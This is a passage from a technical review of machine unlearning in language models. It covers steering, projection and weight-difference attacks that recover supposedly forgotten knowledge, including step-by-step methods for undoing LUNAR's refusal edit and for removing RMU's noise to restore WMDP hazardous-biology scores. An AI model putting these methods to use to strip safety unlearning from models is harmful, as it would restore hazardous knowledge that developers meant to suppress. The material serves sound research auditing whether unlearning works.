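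The scoring also seems to give wrong answers a lot of credit. Chen and colleagues kept only the Harry Potter questions that one model answered correctly and the other got wrong. The original model scored 0.973 on these, so the unlearned model should have got nearly all of them wrong, yet it scored 0.568. A count of correct answers, like the one Seyitoğlu and colleagues used, would have been more informative.

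### Five unlearning methods under the same steering

*The Geometry of Ignorance* applies anonymized steering more systematically. To test whether a geometric measure of hidden states could predict recovery, the researchers needed to create many unlearned models and run an attack on each. They made Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B unlearn three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare) by five methods: gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, NPO with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set, and RMU. Their version of DPO used answers about unrelated subjects as the preferred ones, not refusals.

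The steering closely followed the Harry Potter experiment, with a separate vector for each question and the same strength and temperature. The researchers asked 25 questions per subject and sampled 500 answers to each with steering and 500 without.

Their AUC compares scores with and without steering, whereas the AUC in the Harry Potter experiment compared correct answers with wrong ones from the same model. Each question's score is the highest frequency that any answer word reached in the 500 samples, which gives 25 scores with steering and 25 without. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen steered score is higher than a randomly chosen unsteered one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means steering made no overall difference, and a value below 0.5 means it made answer words rarer.

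The researchers also checked whether unlearning had worked. To pass, a model had to score below 0.10 for word overlap on the forget set and keep at least 80% of its original score on the retain set. The table gives the range of results for each method across three models and three subjects. One RMU run is missing.

| Method | Runs that passed | AUC | Answer-word frequency with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
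| None (original models) | – | 0.42–0.50 | 0.26–0.44 |
| Gradient ascent | 9 of 9 | 0.50 in eight runs, 0.02 in one | 0.00 |
| DPO | 8 of 9 | 0.62–0.91 | 0.02–0.34 |
| NPO | 2 of 9 | 0.67–0.93 | 0.28–0.49 |
| NPO with penalty | 2 of 9 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.21–0.49 |
| RMU | 5 of 8 | 0.63–0.90 | 0.26–0.44 |

Steering raised the frequency of answer words in all 35 runs that used an unlearning method other than gradient ascent. In the original models, it made no difference or lowered the frequency slightly, so the vectors don't simply make answer words more common in any model. This comparison doesn't replace a random-direction control on the unlearned models.

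Only gradient ascent consistently kept steering from working, but this isn't good evidence that it removed the knowledge. The steered models produced almost no answer words in any of the nine runs. In the eight runs with an AUC of exactly 0.50, the unsteered models seem to have produced none either, so the comparison was between zeros and zeros. The model could have lost the facts, or it could have become unable to say anything sensible on the subject. Even a model that doesn't know the answer would usually share a few words with it, as Maini and colleagues found on TOFU, but the overlap here was 0.000 in every run.

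The exception, Llama 2 on Shakespeare, had an AUC of 0.02. This would result if the model produced some answer words on 24 of the 25 questions without steering, and none on any question with it. After gradient ascent, this model could apparently still produce some answers through ordinary sampling, and the steering vector then eliminated them.

The other rows also need careful reading, since only 17 of those 35 runs passed the researchers' check. The check was also lenient, because five of the nine original models scored below 0.10 on the forget set before unlearning. The Llama 3 model that unlearned Harry Potter by RMU passed with a score of 0.063, but the original had scored 0.062. Its AUC of 0.90 can hardly reflect recovered answers if its ordinary answers were no worse than before.

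DPO on Llama 3 is a cleaner case. Word overlap on the forget set fell to between 0.000 and 0.017, and steering gave AUCs of 0.62 to 0.72. But the average frequency of answer words with steering was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the original model with steering. Steering made the answers only slightly less rare in the unlearned models, and the AUC doesn't measure the size of that gain because it depends only on the order of the scores.

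The researchers also tried prompts on the same models. Showing a model five example questions and answers on the subject changed its accuracy by between −12 and +8 percentage points, and often not at all. Optimized suffixes succeeded on all five test questions in many runs. But this test did not simply measure how much a model knew, because the suffixes' recorded success rate was zero on all nine original models, which had not unlearned anything.

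### LUNAR, an unlearning method built on steering

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, use a steering vector to carry out the unlearning itself. They start with a set of reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. These can be harmful requests, which it refuses, or questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature from a made-up place, where it admits that it doesn't know. At one layer they calculate

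r = (mean activation over the reference prompts) − (mean activation over the forget set)

They then train the layer to change its output from a to a + r for prompts in the forget set and to keep it at a for prompts in the retain set. The training changes only one weight matrix, the last one in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. After that, the model responds to questions about the forget set by explaining that it can't answer. The changed matrix has the same effect as adding r during the run, so no one has to add the vector.

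Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on TOFU and on PISTOL, a benchmark of synthetic contracts. The PISTOL dataset they used has 20 contracts between companies with random names, and 20 questions about each, such as when the contract between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA took effect. After LUNAR, Llama 2 scored 0.007 for word overlap on the forget set and 0.922 on the retain set. A reference model trained without the forgotten contract scored 0.341 on it because it guessed. When asked for the date, it gave a wrong one in the right format. Shen and colleagues regard such guessing as a fault and prefer an unlearned model to respond that it lacks the information.

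They also reported that LUNAR resists attackers who have the weights. Their results for Llama 2 on the forgotten contract were as follows:

| Attack | Word overlap with correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 |
| Skipping the edited layers | 0.117 |
| Subtracting the exact vector r | 0.000 |
| Subtracting a vector estimated from the unlearned model | 0.025 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.167 |
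| Paraphrasing the questions | 0.019 |

The researchers edited three layers instead of one to defend against the layer-skipping attack. Some of the remaining overlap came from questions with only two possible answers, such as whether the customer or the seller pays for shipping.

Subtracting r failed, which is surprising because LUNAR trains the model to add r. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model can express ignorance from a broad region of its activation space, but needs a precise location to recall a particular fact. Training never matches the target a + r exactly, so subtracting r brings the activation close to the original a, but not close enough to recover the fact. If this is right, the fact may still be in the model, and someone who reversed the change more accurately might be able to recover it.

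### Undoing LUNAR without the original model

In 2026 a researcher tested this in a short project on Llama 2 7B, using a forget set from PISTOL. After unlearning with LUNAR, the model answered about 5% of the forget-set questions correctly on a single try. With 16 tries per question, it got at least one correct answer for about 30% of them, though some of these may have been lucky guesses.

The researcher first used the original weights to find out how much knowledge could be recovered. The edited matrix differed from the original almost entirely along one direction. Projecting that direction out of the layer's output raised the share of correct answers to 100%. This shows that the rest of the model could still produce every answer, which is plausible because LUNAR leaves all the other weights unchanged.

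The next attack used only the unlearned model, and the researcher did not tell it which layer LUNAR had changed. It had four steps:

1. Collect forget-set prompts that the model refuses and other prompts that it answers.
2. At each of the 32 layers, subtract the mean activation over the answered prompts from the mean over the refused ones.
3. Find the layer where this difference is unusually large.
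4. Remove part of the component along that direction from the layer's output while the model answers.

Layer 22, the layer LUNAR had edited, stood out. The direction almost matched the one from the weight comparison, with a cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means identical. Removing part of it, at a strength of 0.5, raised correct answers from about 5% to 45%. Higher strengths produced garbled text, and lower ones produced plausible but wrong answers.

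This result is very different from the 0.025 that Shen and colleagues obtained with a vector estimated from the unlearned model. They subtracted the same vector from every activation, while the later attack used a partial projection, which removes more from activations that lie further along the direction. That may have suited the uneven changes left by LUNAR's training. The researcher also reported the best result from a range of strengths and edited layer 22, whereas Shen and colleagues had chosen layer 19 for this model. The scores aren't directly comparable either, because one is an average word overlap and the other is a share of correct answers.

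Anonymized steering is meant to strengthen the answer, whereas the attack on LUNAR is meant to find and weaken the signal that produces the refusal. The direction used in the attack contains no information about any particular contract, so the specific dates and addresses in the correct answers must come from the model. This is fairly direct evidence that LUNAR suppresses the knowledge, at least in this setting.

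The size of the effect is less certain. For a single contract with 20 questions, 45% would be only nine answers. A model that stops refusing will also guess, and the reference model's overlap of 0.341 shows that guesses about these contracts can score quite well. Running the same questions on a model that never saw the contract would show how many of the nine to expect from guessing. The project reports neither this comparison nor a random-direction control.

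The researcher also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the unlearned model when its answer matched the reference closely enough. The share of questions it answered correctly on a single try rose from 5% to 60%. Like the fine-tuning result, this is weaker evidence than the projection, because the training changes the weights and computing the reward requires the right answers.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models unlearned by redirecting their activations, including towards refusal, remained open to attacks that modify the weights. The attack on LUNAR assumes that the auditor already has questions from the forget set, but these may not be hard to obtain. By searching for unusual refusals, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) reconstructed up to 95% of such questions from the text answers of models unlearned with LUNAR, DPO or NPO (*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned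 Models*).

Synthetic contracts are an easy target in some respects, because the model learned them in a brief round of fine-tuning and LUNAR changed only one layer. Facts from pretraining may be spread more widely through a model, and the researcher suggests that redirecting activations at several layers could make the change harder to find and reverse. Shen and colleagues recommend editing several layers when attackers might be able to skip one, but the researcher didn't test multi-layer edits.

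## Controlled experiments with the original model and invented facts

An auditor with both the original and unlearned models can build a model-contrast vector, which measures how unlearning changed the activations. Subtracting this vector from the unlearned model's activations may reverse some of the change. Xiang and colleagues tried this in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, using a vector built so that it couldn't contain the missing answers. They estimated that steering recovered about half of the unlearned knowledge from one model and about 90% from another.

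### Facts with a known source

Xiang and colleagues used TOFU's 200 invented authors and translated the questions and answers from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned the released base models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on all 200 authors to produce the original models, then made those models unlearn two of the authors to produce the unlearned models. Because the authors are invented, fine-tuning was the only source of facts about them, whereas models also learn about Harry Potter in pretraining.

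Facts about invented people can still be easy to guess. When Maini and colleagues first used a generic prompt to have GPT-4 invent authors, most had birth years between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". Another language model might have guessed such details without seeing the data. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and took words for the titles from a database of real books.

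TOFU came out before either base model, so some of it could have leaked into their training data. Xiang and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Before fine-tuning, the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones was 0.44 for Qwen and 0.37 for Gemma, about the same as Maini and colleagues measured for older models.

To score the answers, Xiang and colleagues used a separate model that judges whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score for an answer is

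S = ½(E₁ + E₂) × (1 − C) × (1 − N)

where E₁ is the probability that the model's answer implies the correct one, E₂ the probability of the reverse, C the probability of a contradiction and N the probability that neither holds. If a correct paraphrase gets E₁ = 0.95, E₂ = 0.85, C = 0.01 and N = 0.04, it scores 0.86. An answer with the wrong city might get E₁ = E₂ = 0.02, C = 0.90 and N = 0.08, and would score about 0.002. Human evaluators agreed with this measure on 89% of the samples they checked. In the three languages where the researchers also tested word overlap, it agreed with the evaluators only 62% to 68% of the time.

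The main unlearning method was DPO, with preferred answers drawn from a pool of 100 polite refusals. Before unlearning, the Qwen model fine-tuned in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the two authors it would be trained to forget. Afterward it scored about 3, averaged over five random choices of those authors. For example, when asked for the genre of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an original model answered "French literature" and the unlearned one replied that it wasn't familiar with the topic.

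### Unlearning a second group of authors

Steering might put back information that the unlearned model no longer had if the vector is built in the obvious way, by running both models on questions about the two forgotten authors and subtracting their activations. By the end of a question, the original model's activations may already contain part of the answer. Averaging over 40 questions about two people would weaken this information but might not remove it, and something common to many of the answers, such as an author's nationality, could remain.

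Xiang and colleagues avoided this by making a copy of the original model unlearn some other authors:

1. They chose authors from the retain set to form an auxiliary forget set.
2. They made a copy of the original model unlearn these authors, which gave an auxiliary model.
3. They ran the original and auxiliary models on questions about the auxiliary authors, and recorded the activations at the last token of each question, layer by layer.
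4. They averaged the difference at each layer to get a steering vector for that layer.
5. They subtracted these vectors from the activations of the model that had unlearned the real targets, while it answered questions about them.

At a given layer, let o(x) be the original model's activation for question x, and a(x) the auxiliary model's. The researchers rescaled every activation to length one, so that long ones wouldn't dominate, and added up the differences:

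s = Σₓ [a(x)/|a(x)| − o(x)/|o(x)|]

They then rescaled the sum to length one, so that g = s/|s|. This vector points from the original model towards the auxiliary one, which is the direction in which unlearning moved the activations. Steering therefore subtracts it:

h′ = h − α|h|g

Here h is the unlearned model's activation at the last token. The researchers repeated the subtraction for every new token of the answer. Because the formula includes |h|, α sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

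A vector made this way can't supply the missing answers. Both models in the subtraction had learned about the target authors and had not unlearned them, and the questions used to make the vector were about other people. The vector at each layer is also the same for every question, so it couldn't contain 40 different answers. If the steered model gives one author's genre and another's birthplace correctly, those details must come from its own weights or from the wording of the question.

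The vector may still contain general information about the subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that the activation differences between base models and their fine-tuned versions contain information about the fine-tuning subject, even when the models process unrelated text. In the TOFU experiment, the auxiliary model had just learned to stop giving biographical details, so subtracting the vector might encourage such details. That could help the model answer with a city when the question calls for one, but it wouldn't help the model choose the correct city.

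### A shift of half the activation's length

For Qwen, Xiang and colleagues steered three successive layers, with α = 0.5 for English questions. Each layer has its own g of length one. The following example uses invented activations of two numbers each.

| Layer | Activation h | Length of h | g | α\|h\|g | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (6, 8) | 10 | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (6, 3) |
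| Second | (8, 6) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | (5, 2) |
| Third | (12, 5) | 13 | (0, 1) | (0, 6.5) | (12, −1.5) |

Steering shifts the activation at each layer by half its length, which is 5, 5 and 6.5 for the three layers. The model then computes the next layer's activation from the shifted one, so the (8, 6) in the second row already reflects the first shift.

In the third row, the component along g goes from 5 to −1.5. With α = 0.5, this overshoot happens whenever the angle between h and g is more than 60 degrees. The shift is also large compared with the change it is meant to reverse. Two activations of equal length that differ by half that length have a cosine similarity of 0.875. In Xiang and colleagues' layer measurements, the original and unlearned models' activations stay very similar through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Steering in the middle layers therefore probably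 pushes hard against the effect of unlearning rather than reversing it exactly.

The researchers used even larger shifts in other cases. For Qwen, α was 0.5 in Chinese and 0.8 in German, Russian and Turkish. For Gemma, they steered more layers at once, with α = 0.8 in English, 1.0 in Chinese and 1.2 in the other three languages, where each shift was longer than the activation. They later found that they could steer every layer with a much smaller α, without having to choose a range of layers.

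### What steering recovered

On Qwen, steering the middle and later layers recovered over half of the English score lost to unlearning. On Gemma, steering restored nearly all of the original model's performance across the five languages. The researchers steered Gemma more strongly and over more layers, so its better result doesn't necessarily mean that it had retained more of the facts.

Steering worked on these facts even though they were as narrow as those in the anonymized-prompt experiment on TOFU, where it failed. A narrow subject therefore doesn't always prevent steering from working. The TOFU experiment used a smaller model and amplified the effect of the author's name, whereas this one steered against a change that unlearning had made.

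The vector built from English questions also recovered part of the forget set in the other four languages, particularly Chinese. When Xiang and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with a vector built from Chinese questions, the best recovery rates were 68% for English, 56% for Turkish, 50% for Chinese, 42% for German and 38% for Russian. The Chinese vector worked better on English and Turkish than on Chinese, which suggests that it didn't consist mainly of information about Chinese words. However, the researchers chose steering strengths separately for different languages, so the transfer wasn't entirely automatic.

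They also tested Gemma models that had undergone unlearning by gradient ascent or NPO. The table compares the best recovery figures with the scores before and after unlearning. The before and after scores come from the paper's tests of models fine-tuned and unlearned in a single language, which are probably the models used for steering.

| | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
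| Score before unlearning | 97 | 91 | 95 | 90 | 91 |
| Score after gradient ascent | 5 | 51 | 6 | 11 | 22 |
| Recovery figure with steering | 56 | 81 | 42 | 62 | 52 |
| Score after NPO | 12 | 22 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Recovery figure with steering | 69 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 51 |

Xiang and colleagues call these figures "best recovery scores", which could mean either the final score or the share of the lost score that steering restored. On either reading, steering recovered between about 40% and 80% of what the models had lost. The highest figure, 81 for Chinese after gradient ascent, came from the model that had unlearned least, which still scored 51 without steering.

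Random vectors of matched length brought only small gains, so the answers are unlikely to have come back just because steering disturbed the model. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers chose strengths for Qwen that suited the real vectors and reused them for the random ones. For Gemma, they set α to 1.0 for the random vectors in every language, but to between 0.8 and 1.2 for the real ones. Random directions are also a weak control, since most directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have little to do with what the model is computing. A stricter control would use the difference between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on an unrelated task.

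### Is steering only undoing a refusal?

DPO trained the models to decline, and Xiang and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the question, just before the auxiliary model would begin a reply such as "I'm not sure". A large part of g may therefore be a signal to decline. This would explain why one vector worked across authors and languages, since a model could use the same signal for all of them.

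The recovered answers would still show that DPO had left the facts in place. Similarly, the attack on LUNAR in *Red teaming LLM unlearning* brought back details of invented contracts by removing a refusal signal. But if refusal were the whole explanation, the result would be weak evidence about unlearning methods that don't teach a model to decline.

The results for gradient ascent and NPO suggest that steering does more than undo refusals. Both methods lower the probability of the correct answer without training the model to refuse. Xiang and colleagues also made NPO stricter than usual by comparing the answer's current probability with its probability under the base model, which had never learned the fact, instead of under the original model. The training pressure therefore stays strong until the answer is less likely than it would be under the base model. Steering still recovered much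 of the lost score.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, offers an explanation for gradient ascent that may apply here. Models trained to forget one kind of content, such as theft, also tend to stop answering about related content, such as bomb-making. The survey takes this as a sign that the model still recognizes the material it was supposed to forget, and that training has made this recognition a cue to suppress the answer. The auxiliary design fits this account well, because a vector measured on one group of authors should restore facts about another if unlearning attached much the same cue to both. There would be little reason to expect this if unlearning deleted facts one by one.

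Refusal may still account for some of the difference between methods. In English, recovery in Gemma was about 56% after gradient ascent and 69% after NPO, compared with about 90% overall after DPO. A refusal may be easier to undo than other forms of suppression, but a single model and a few dozen questions are limited evidence.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a short project by a single researcher in 2026, used projection with model-contrast vectors on models that had unlearned hazardous biology. One of them had learned to answer "I don't know", and projection recovered only 19% of its lost score. The test was multiple choice and compared the probabilities of the four options, so the model could not decline to answer, and removing a refusal could not by itself have raised the score. The facts, model and training all differed from those in the TOFU experiment, but the low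 figure is another reason not to expect 90% recovery whenever a model has learned to say that it doesn't know.

### How far the result reaches

Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength and the number of layers based on how well the model answered questions about the lost authors. They also tried every possible starting layer and kept the one that scored best against the correct answers. They did this to estimate the most an attacker could extract with perfect tuning. With 40 questions, each answer is worth 2.5 points, so picking the best of many settings could easily add several points by luck. It is very unlikely to account for a rise from 3 to 50.

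The researchers could have removed this doubt without collecting new data. The auxiliary model had also unlearned facts that they knew. They could have tuned the steering on those facts and then applied it once, with the same settings, to the real targets.

Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter the unlearned model's activations and knows what subject it has unlearned. This scenario is somewhat artificial, because the vector requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. An attacker without it might make the unlearned model unlearn more authors and build the vector from the difference between the two versions, but the researchers didn't test this. For now, the method is more useful to a developer who wants to check whether unlearning worked.

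The experiment is also small. The model unlearns only two authors, 1% of the dataset, and the questions cover simple facts. Unlearning twenty authors, or a subject that requires reasoning, might change the model less uniformly, and a single direction per layer would capture that change less well. Xiang and colleagues limit their conclusions to retrieving facts after small amounts of unlearning.

The result may also be less typical because the model learned the facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference with real facts. Another version of the paper, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, describes a benchmark of 28,600 facts from Wikidata. Fine-tuning a model on the forget set before unlearning made the forgetting smoother, and the model kept 10% to 50% more of what it was supposed to retain. The extra fine-tuning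 may have made the facts easier to isolate. If so, the change made by unlearning could also be more uniform for TOFU's invented authors than for facts from pretraining, and easier to reverse with one vector. Nobody has yet run the auxiliary-forget-set experiment on facts from pretraining, although it would need only a list of people or places that the model already knows.

### Comparison with a model that never learned the facts

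As with the attack on LUNAR, some of the correct answers may be guesses. For example, the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti strongly hints at where the author was born. Xiang and colleagues don't report how a reference model never trained on the forgotten authors would do under the same steering. Because the authors are invented, this would be easy to test by fine-tuning the base model on the other 198, applying the same vector, and counting the correct answers. Guessing is unlikely to produce a score close to Gemma's 90%, but it could account for a noticeable part of the weaker results.

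In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) do use such a reference model, but they replace activations instead of steering them. They run the original model on a TOFU question together with its correct answer. They replace its activations at one layer, just before the words that state the fact, with those that another model computed for the same text. They then measure how far the log-probability of those words falls.

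They do this with activations from the reference model, which gives a fall of R at each layer, and again with activations from the unlearned model, which gives a fall of U. If the unlearned model is as ignorant as the reference model, U should be about as large as R. If it has kept the fact, U should be close to zero. The score for a fact is

Σ R × (U/R) / Σ R

with the ratio U/R limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the sums taken over layers where R is above a small threshold. Suppose that R is 4 at one layer and 1 at another, and that U is 1 at both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is (4 × 0.25 + 1 × 1)/5 = 0.4. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it has fallen to the level of a model that never had it.

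Lee and colleagues tested the score on models trained without part of the forget set. For a Llama model with one billion weights, the score was 0.15 when 10% of the forget set was left out of training and 0.50 when half was left out. They also compared 30 models trained on the forgotten authors with 30 trained without them. The score separated the two groups more reliably than word overlap did, with an AUC of 0.971 compared with 0.722.

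*TULIP* (2026) points out that in experiments of this type, the model receiving the activation already knows the fact, so its later layers may supply the fact even if the activation didn't contain it. Comparison with the reference model, which never learned the fact, partly addresses this objection. At the layers that count towards the score, the reference model's activations make the answer less likely, so the later layers can't fully supply the fact by themselves. But an unlearned model's activation might still identify the author without containing the fact, and that could be enough of a cue for the receiving model to complete it.

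Steering doesn't have this weakness, because the unlearned model produces the whole answer with its own weights. Combining the two designs would give stronger evidence than either alone. The combined experiment would steer the unlearned model with a vector from auxiliary authors and steer a never-trained reference model in the same way for comparison.

Model-contrast vectors are still uncommon in tests on ordinary facts. Researchers have used them more often in work on hazardous knowledge, where it is hard to train a model that never had that knowledge.

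## Tests on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks

Anyone can download both the language model Zephyr-7B and the version that Li and colleagues unlearned with RMU, so building a model-contrast vector from the pair is easy. Researchers have done this for several unlearned models, mostly using projection instead of addition. On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, they recovered anywhere from none to all of the score lost to unlearning. However, these scores can rise for reasons other than recovered knowledge.

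### Removing the noise from an RMU model

In July 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai spent a few days examining a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, which trains activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. They ran the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous prompts and compared the activations layer by layer. The activations stayed close until the layer that RMU targets, where the unlearned model's suddenly became much longer and pointed in a different direction. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works mostly by overwhelming the activations with a signal unrelated to the question, so that the model writes gibberish.

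*Beyond Forgetting* supports this account. Its researchers trained Zephyr-7B with a variant of RMU that adds a vector of their choice to the original activations. A random vector lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%, and a vector associated with truthful answers lowered it to 28.2%, so the vector's direction made little difference to how far accuracy fell. They also explain that the random vector has to stay the same throughout training because a vector that changed at every step would push the activations in unrelated directions, and the effects wouldn't accumulate. A fixed direction is also easier to find and remove.

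Arditi and Chughtai computed the difference between the original and unlearned models' mean activations, once for biology prompts and once for cybersecurity prompts, which gave them two directions. They then projected both directions out of the unlearned model's activations throughout the network. The model wrote coherent text again, and its activations became much more like the original model's. It regained about 71% of its lost score on the biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

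Arditi and Chughtai took this to mean that RMU has both a shallow and a deeper mechanism. The shallow one adds noise, which projection removes. They attributed the rest of the performance loss to the deeper one, which keeps the knowledge inaccessible even without the noise. RMU changes what certain units in the network write into the activations, but not which inputs those units respond to. Units that once contributed something useful on hazardous topics may now write noise instead, and removing that noise doesn't restore their earlier contribution. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

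Later that year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found little sign of the deeper mechanism in the same model. They removed a separately calculated direction at each layer, rather than one direction everywhere. This probably works better because each layer transforms the noise it receives, so a direction measured at one layer doesn't quite fit the next. They also tested NPO and DPO models, with the following results on the biology questions. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

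| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score with projection | Share of lost score regained | General knowledge, without and with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 101% | 57.1%, 57.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 45% | 52.1%, 45.6% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% | 62% | 49.7%, 46.7% |

The original model scored 64.4%, and using a single direction had raised the RMU model's score to 54.2%. Projecting only at the layers that RMU had retrained was enough for a full recovery. On the cybersecurity questions, the RMU model went from 27.7% to 41.6%, close to the original's 42.6%. Projection can't add information, so the model must still have contained whatever it used to pick these answers. The shortfall with a single direction seems to have come mostly from noise that the direction missed, rather than from a deeper loss.

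Łucki and colleagues see signs of deep unlearning in the NPO model, which regained less. But projection also lowered that model's general-knowledge score by 6.5 points, and this damage may have held down its biology score too. On a version of NPO trained to unlearn cybersecurity, projection at every layer reduced general knowledge to the level of guessing. When the researchers built the directions from the unlearned model alone, by contrasting its activations on hazardous and ordinary text, the NPO model reached 49.4%, above the earlier 45.1%. This version was weaker for RMU, at 52.5% to 54.6%, but still recovered at least about two-thirds of the lost score.

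### Directions from the weights

Most of these methods run at least one model on text about the hazardous subject. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) get their directions from the weights, with no forget set. For a given weight matrix, they subtract the original model's values from the unlearned model's:

ΔW = W(unlearned) − W(original)

They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. If a is the vector that enters the matrix, the change that unlearning makes to the output is

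ΔW a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each v is a unit-length input direction, each u is a unit-length output direction, and σ is the strength of the part. A part affects the output only when the input has a component along its v, and the change is always along its u.

Suppose the rows of ΔW are (0, 0) and (3, 4). This matrix has a single part, with σ = 5, v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0, 1). For the input (6, 8), v · a is 10, so unlearning adds (0, 50) to the output. For the input (8, −6), v · a is 0, so the output doesn't change. A retrained layer can likewise add a large signal for one kind of text and none for other text. Projecting out u removes the signal, even if no one knows which text triggers it.

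Zhong and Raghunathan did this for the two matrices in each layer that write directly into the activations, and kept the strongest output directions. They ran the unlearned model on ordinary conversations and recorded how closely its activations normally align with each direction. If a new prompt's alignment with a direction falls outside the normal range, their method projects that direction out. The method needs the original model's weights but no hazardous text, although the researchers had to know the subject to filter it out of the ordinary conversations.

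On the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, they report recovering 76.92% of the original biology performance and 38.61% of the original cybersecurity performance. Their raw scores show that these are shares of the score lost in unlearning:

| Questions | Original model | Unlearned model | Unlearned model with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 34.3% |

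Unlearning lowered the model's biology score from 63.7 to 31.2, a loss of 32.5 points. Steering raised it to 56.2, recovering 25.0 of those points, or 76.92%. On cybersecurity, steering recovered 6.1 of the 15.8 points lost, or 38.61%. The steered scores are 88% and 78% of the original scores, but these percentages overstate the recovery because they include what the model retained after unlearning. On cybersecurity, the unlearned model already had 64% of its original score before steering.

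The general-knowledge score barely changed, at 57.0% with steering and 57.1% without. The biology score depended heavily on how readily the method intervened. A more cautious version, which disturbed ordinary text less, reached only 39.7%. The low cybersecurity score is probably due to a limit of the method rather than missing knowledge, since Łucki and colleagues recovered about 93% of the lost score from the same unlearned model.

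The method failed on the public Harry Potter model. It recognized most questions about the books, but even with projection the model placed the spider Aragog on an invented planet. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on replaced text changes a model's beliefs. But Seyitoğlu and colleagues had recovered information from the same model by steering with anonymized prompts, so the failure is not good evidence that the facts were gone. RMU adds one strong signal that a few directions can capture, whereas training on replaced text teaches the model many separate wrong answers. That change may be spread over too many directions for the strongest few to undo.

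### Six unlearned versions of Llama 3

In a short project in August 2026, a researcher applied Arditi and Chughtai's kind of projection to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was trained with RMU and another with NPO. Two more, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, combined these methods with ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), an addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The fifth used GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with added training on the retain set. The sixth used IDK-AP, which trains the model to say "I don't know" when asked about the forget set while still answering other questions. The project recovered only 19% of the IDK-AP model's lost score.

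The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. The table gives the best result for each unlearned model, chosen from several configurations.

| Unlearned model | Share of lost score regained | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| GradDiff | none confirmed | 26.4% | – |
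| NPO-ILU | none confirmed | 27.2% | – |

General knowledge stayed about the same in all cases, so projection hadn't simply improved performance on every test. The RMU result extends the earlier finding from Zephyr to a second model family. Better directions might also allow full recovery here, as Łucki and colleagues achieved on Zephyr. For the same reason, the two failures show only that this form of projection didn't work.

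The project included the controls that many earlier experiments lacked. Neither random directions nor a control direction constructed in the same way as the real one produced any significant recovery. A result in *Beyond Forgetting* shows how weak a control the random directions are, because it limits how often one will line up with any given direction. If activations are d numbers long, the probability that the cosine similarity between the two exceeds ε in size is at most

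2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions. The probability that a random direction has a cosine similarity above 0.1, in absolute value, with a fixed direction is less than one in 300 million. Projecting out a random direction will therefore almost never remove much of the signal that unlearning added. A control direction constructed in the same way as the real one provides better evidence than a random direction.

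The researcher also tested whether unlearning had hidden the answers behind the model's ordinary refusals of harmful requests. Only ILU-RMU had a direction that clearly controlled refusal. Projecting it out reduced refusals from 98% to 0%, but the biology score didn't improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Refusal and unlearning seem to be separate in this model. The IDK-AP model had been trained to say "I don't know" about biology, but it had unexpectedly stopped refusing harmful requests, which the original model refused 98% of the time.

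### What a multiple-choice score measures

In a forced-choice test like WMDP, the evaluation software usually compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. In the simplest account, the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score in percent is

25 + 75k

The original Zephyr's 63.7% on biology would then mean that it knew about 52% of the answers. The RMU version's 31.2% would mean that it knew about 8%, and its 56.2% with steering would mean about 42%. On cybersecurity, even the original model would have known only about 25% of the answers, so there was much less knowledge to lose or recover. The correction doesn't change the share of the lost score that steering regained, because it rescales all three scores in the same way.

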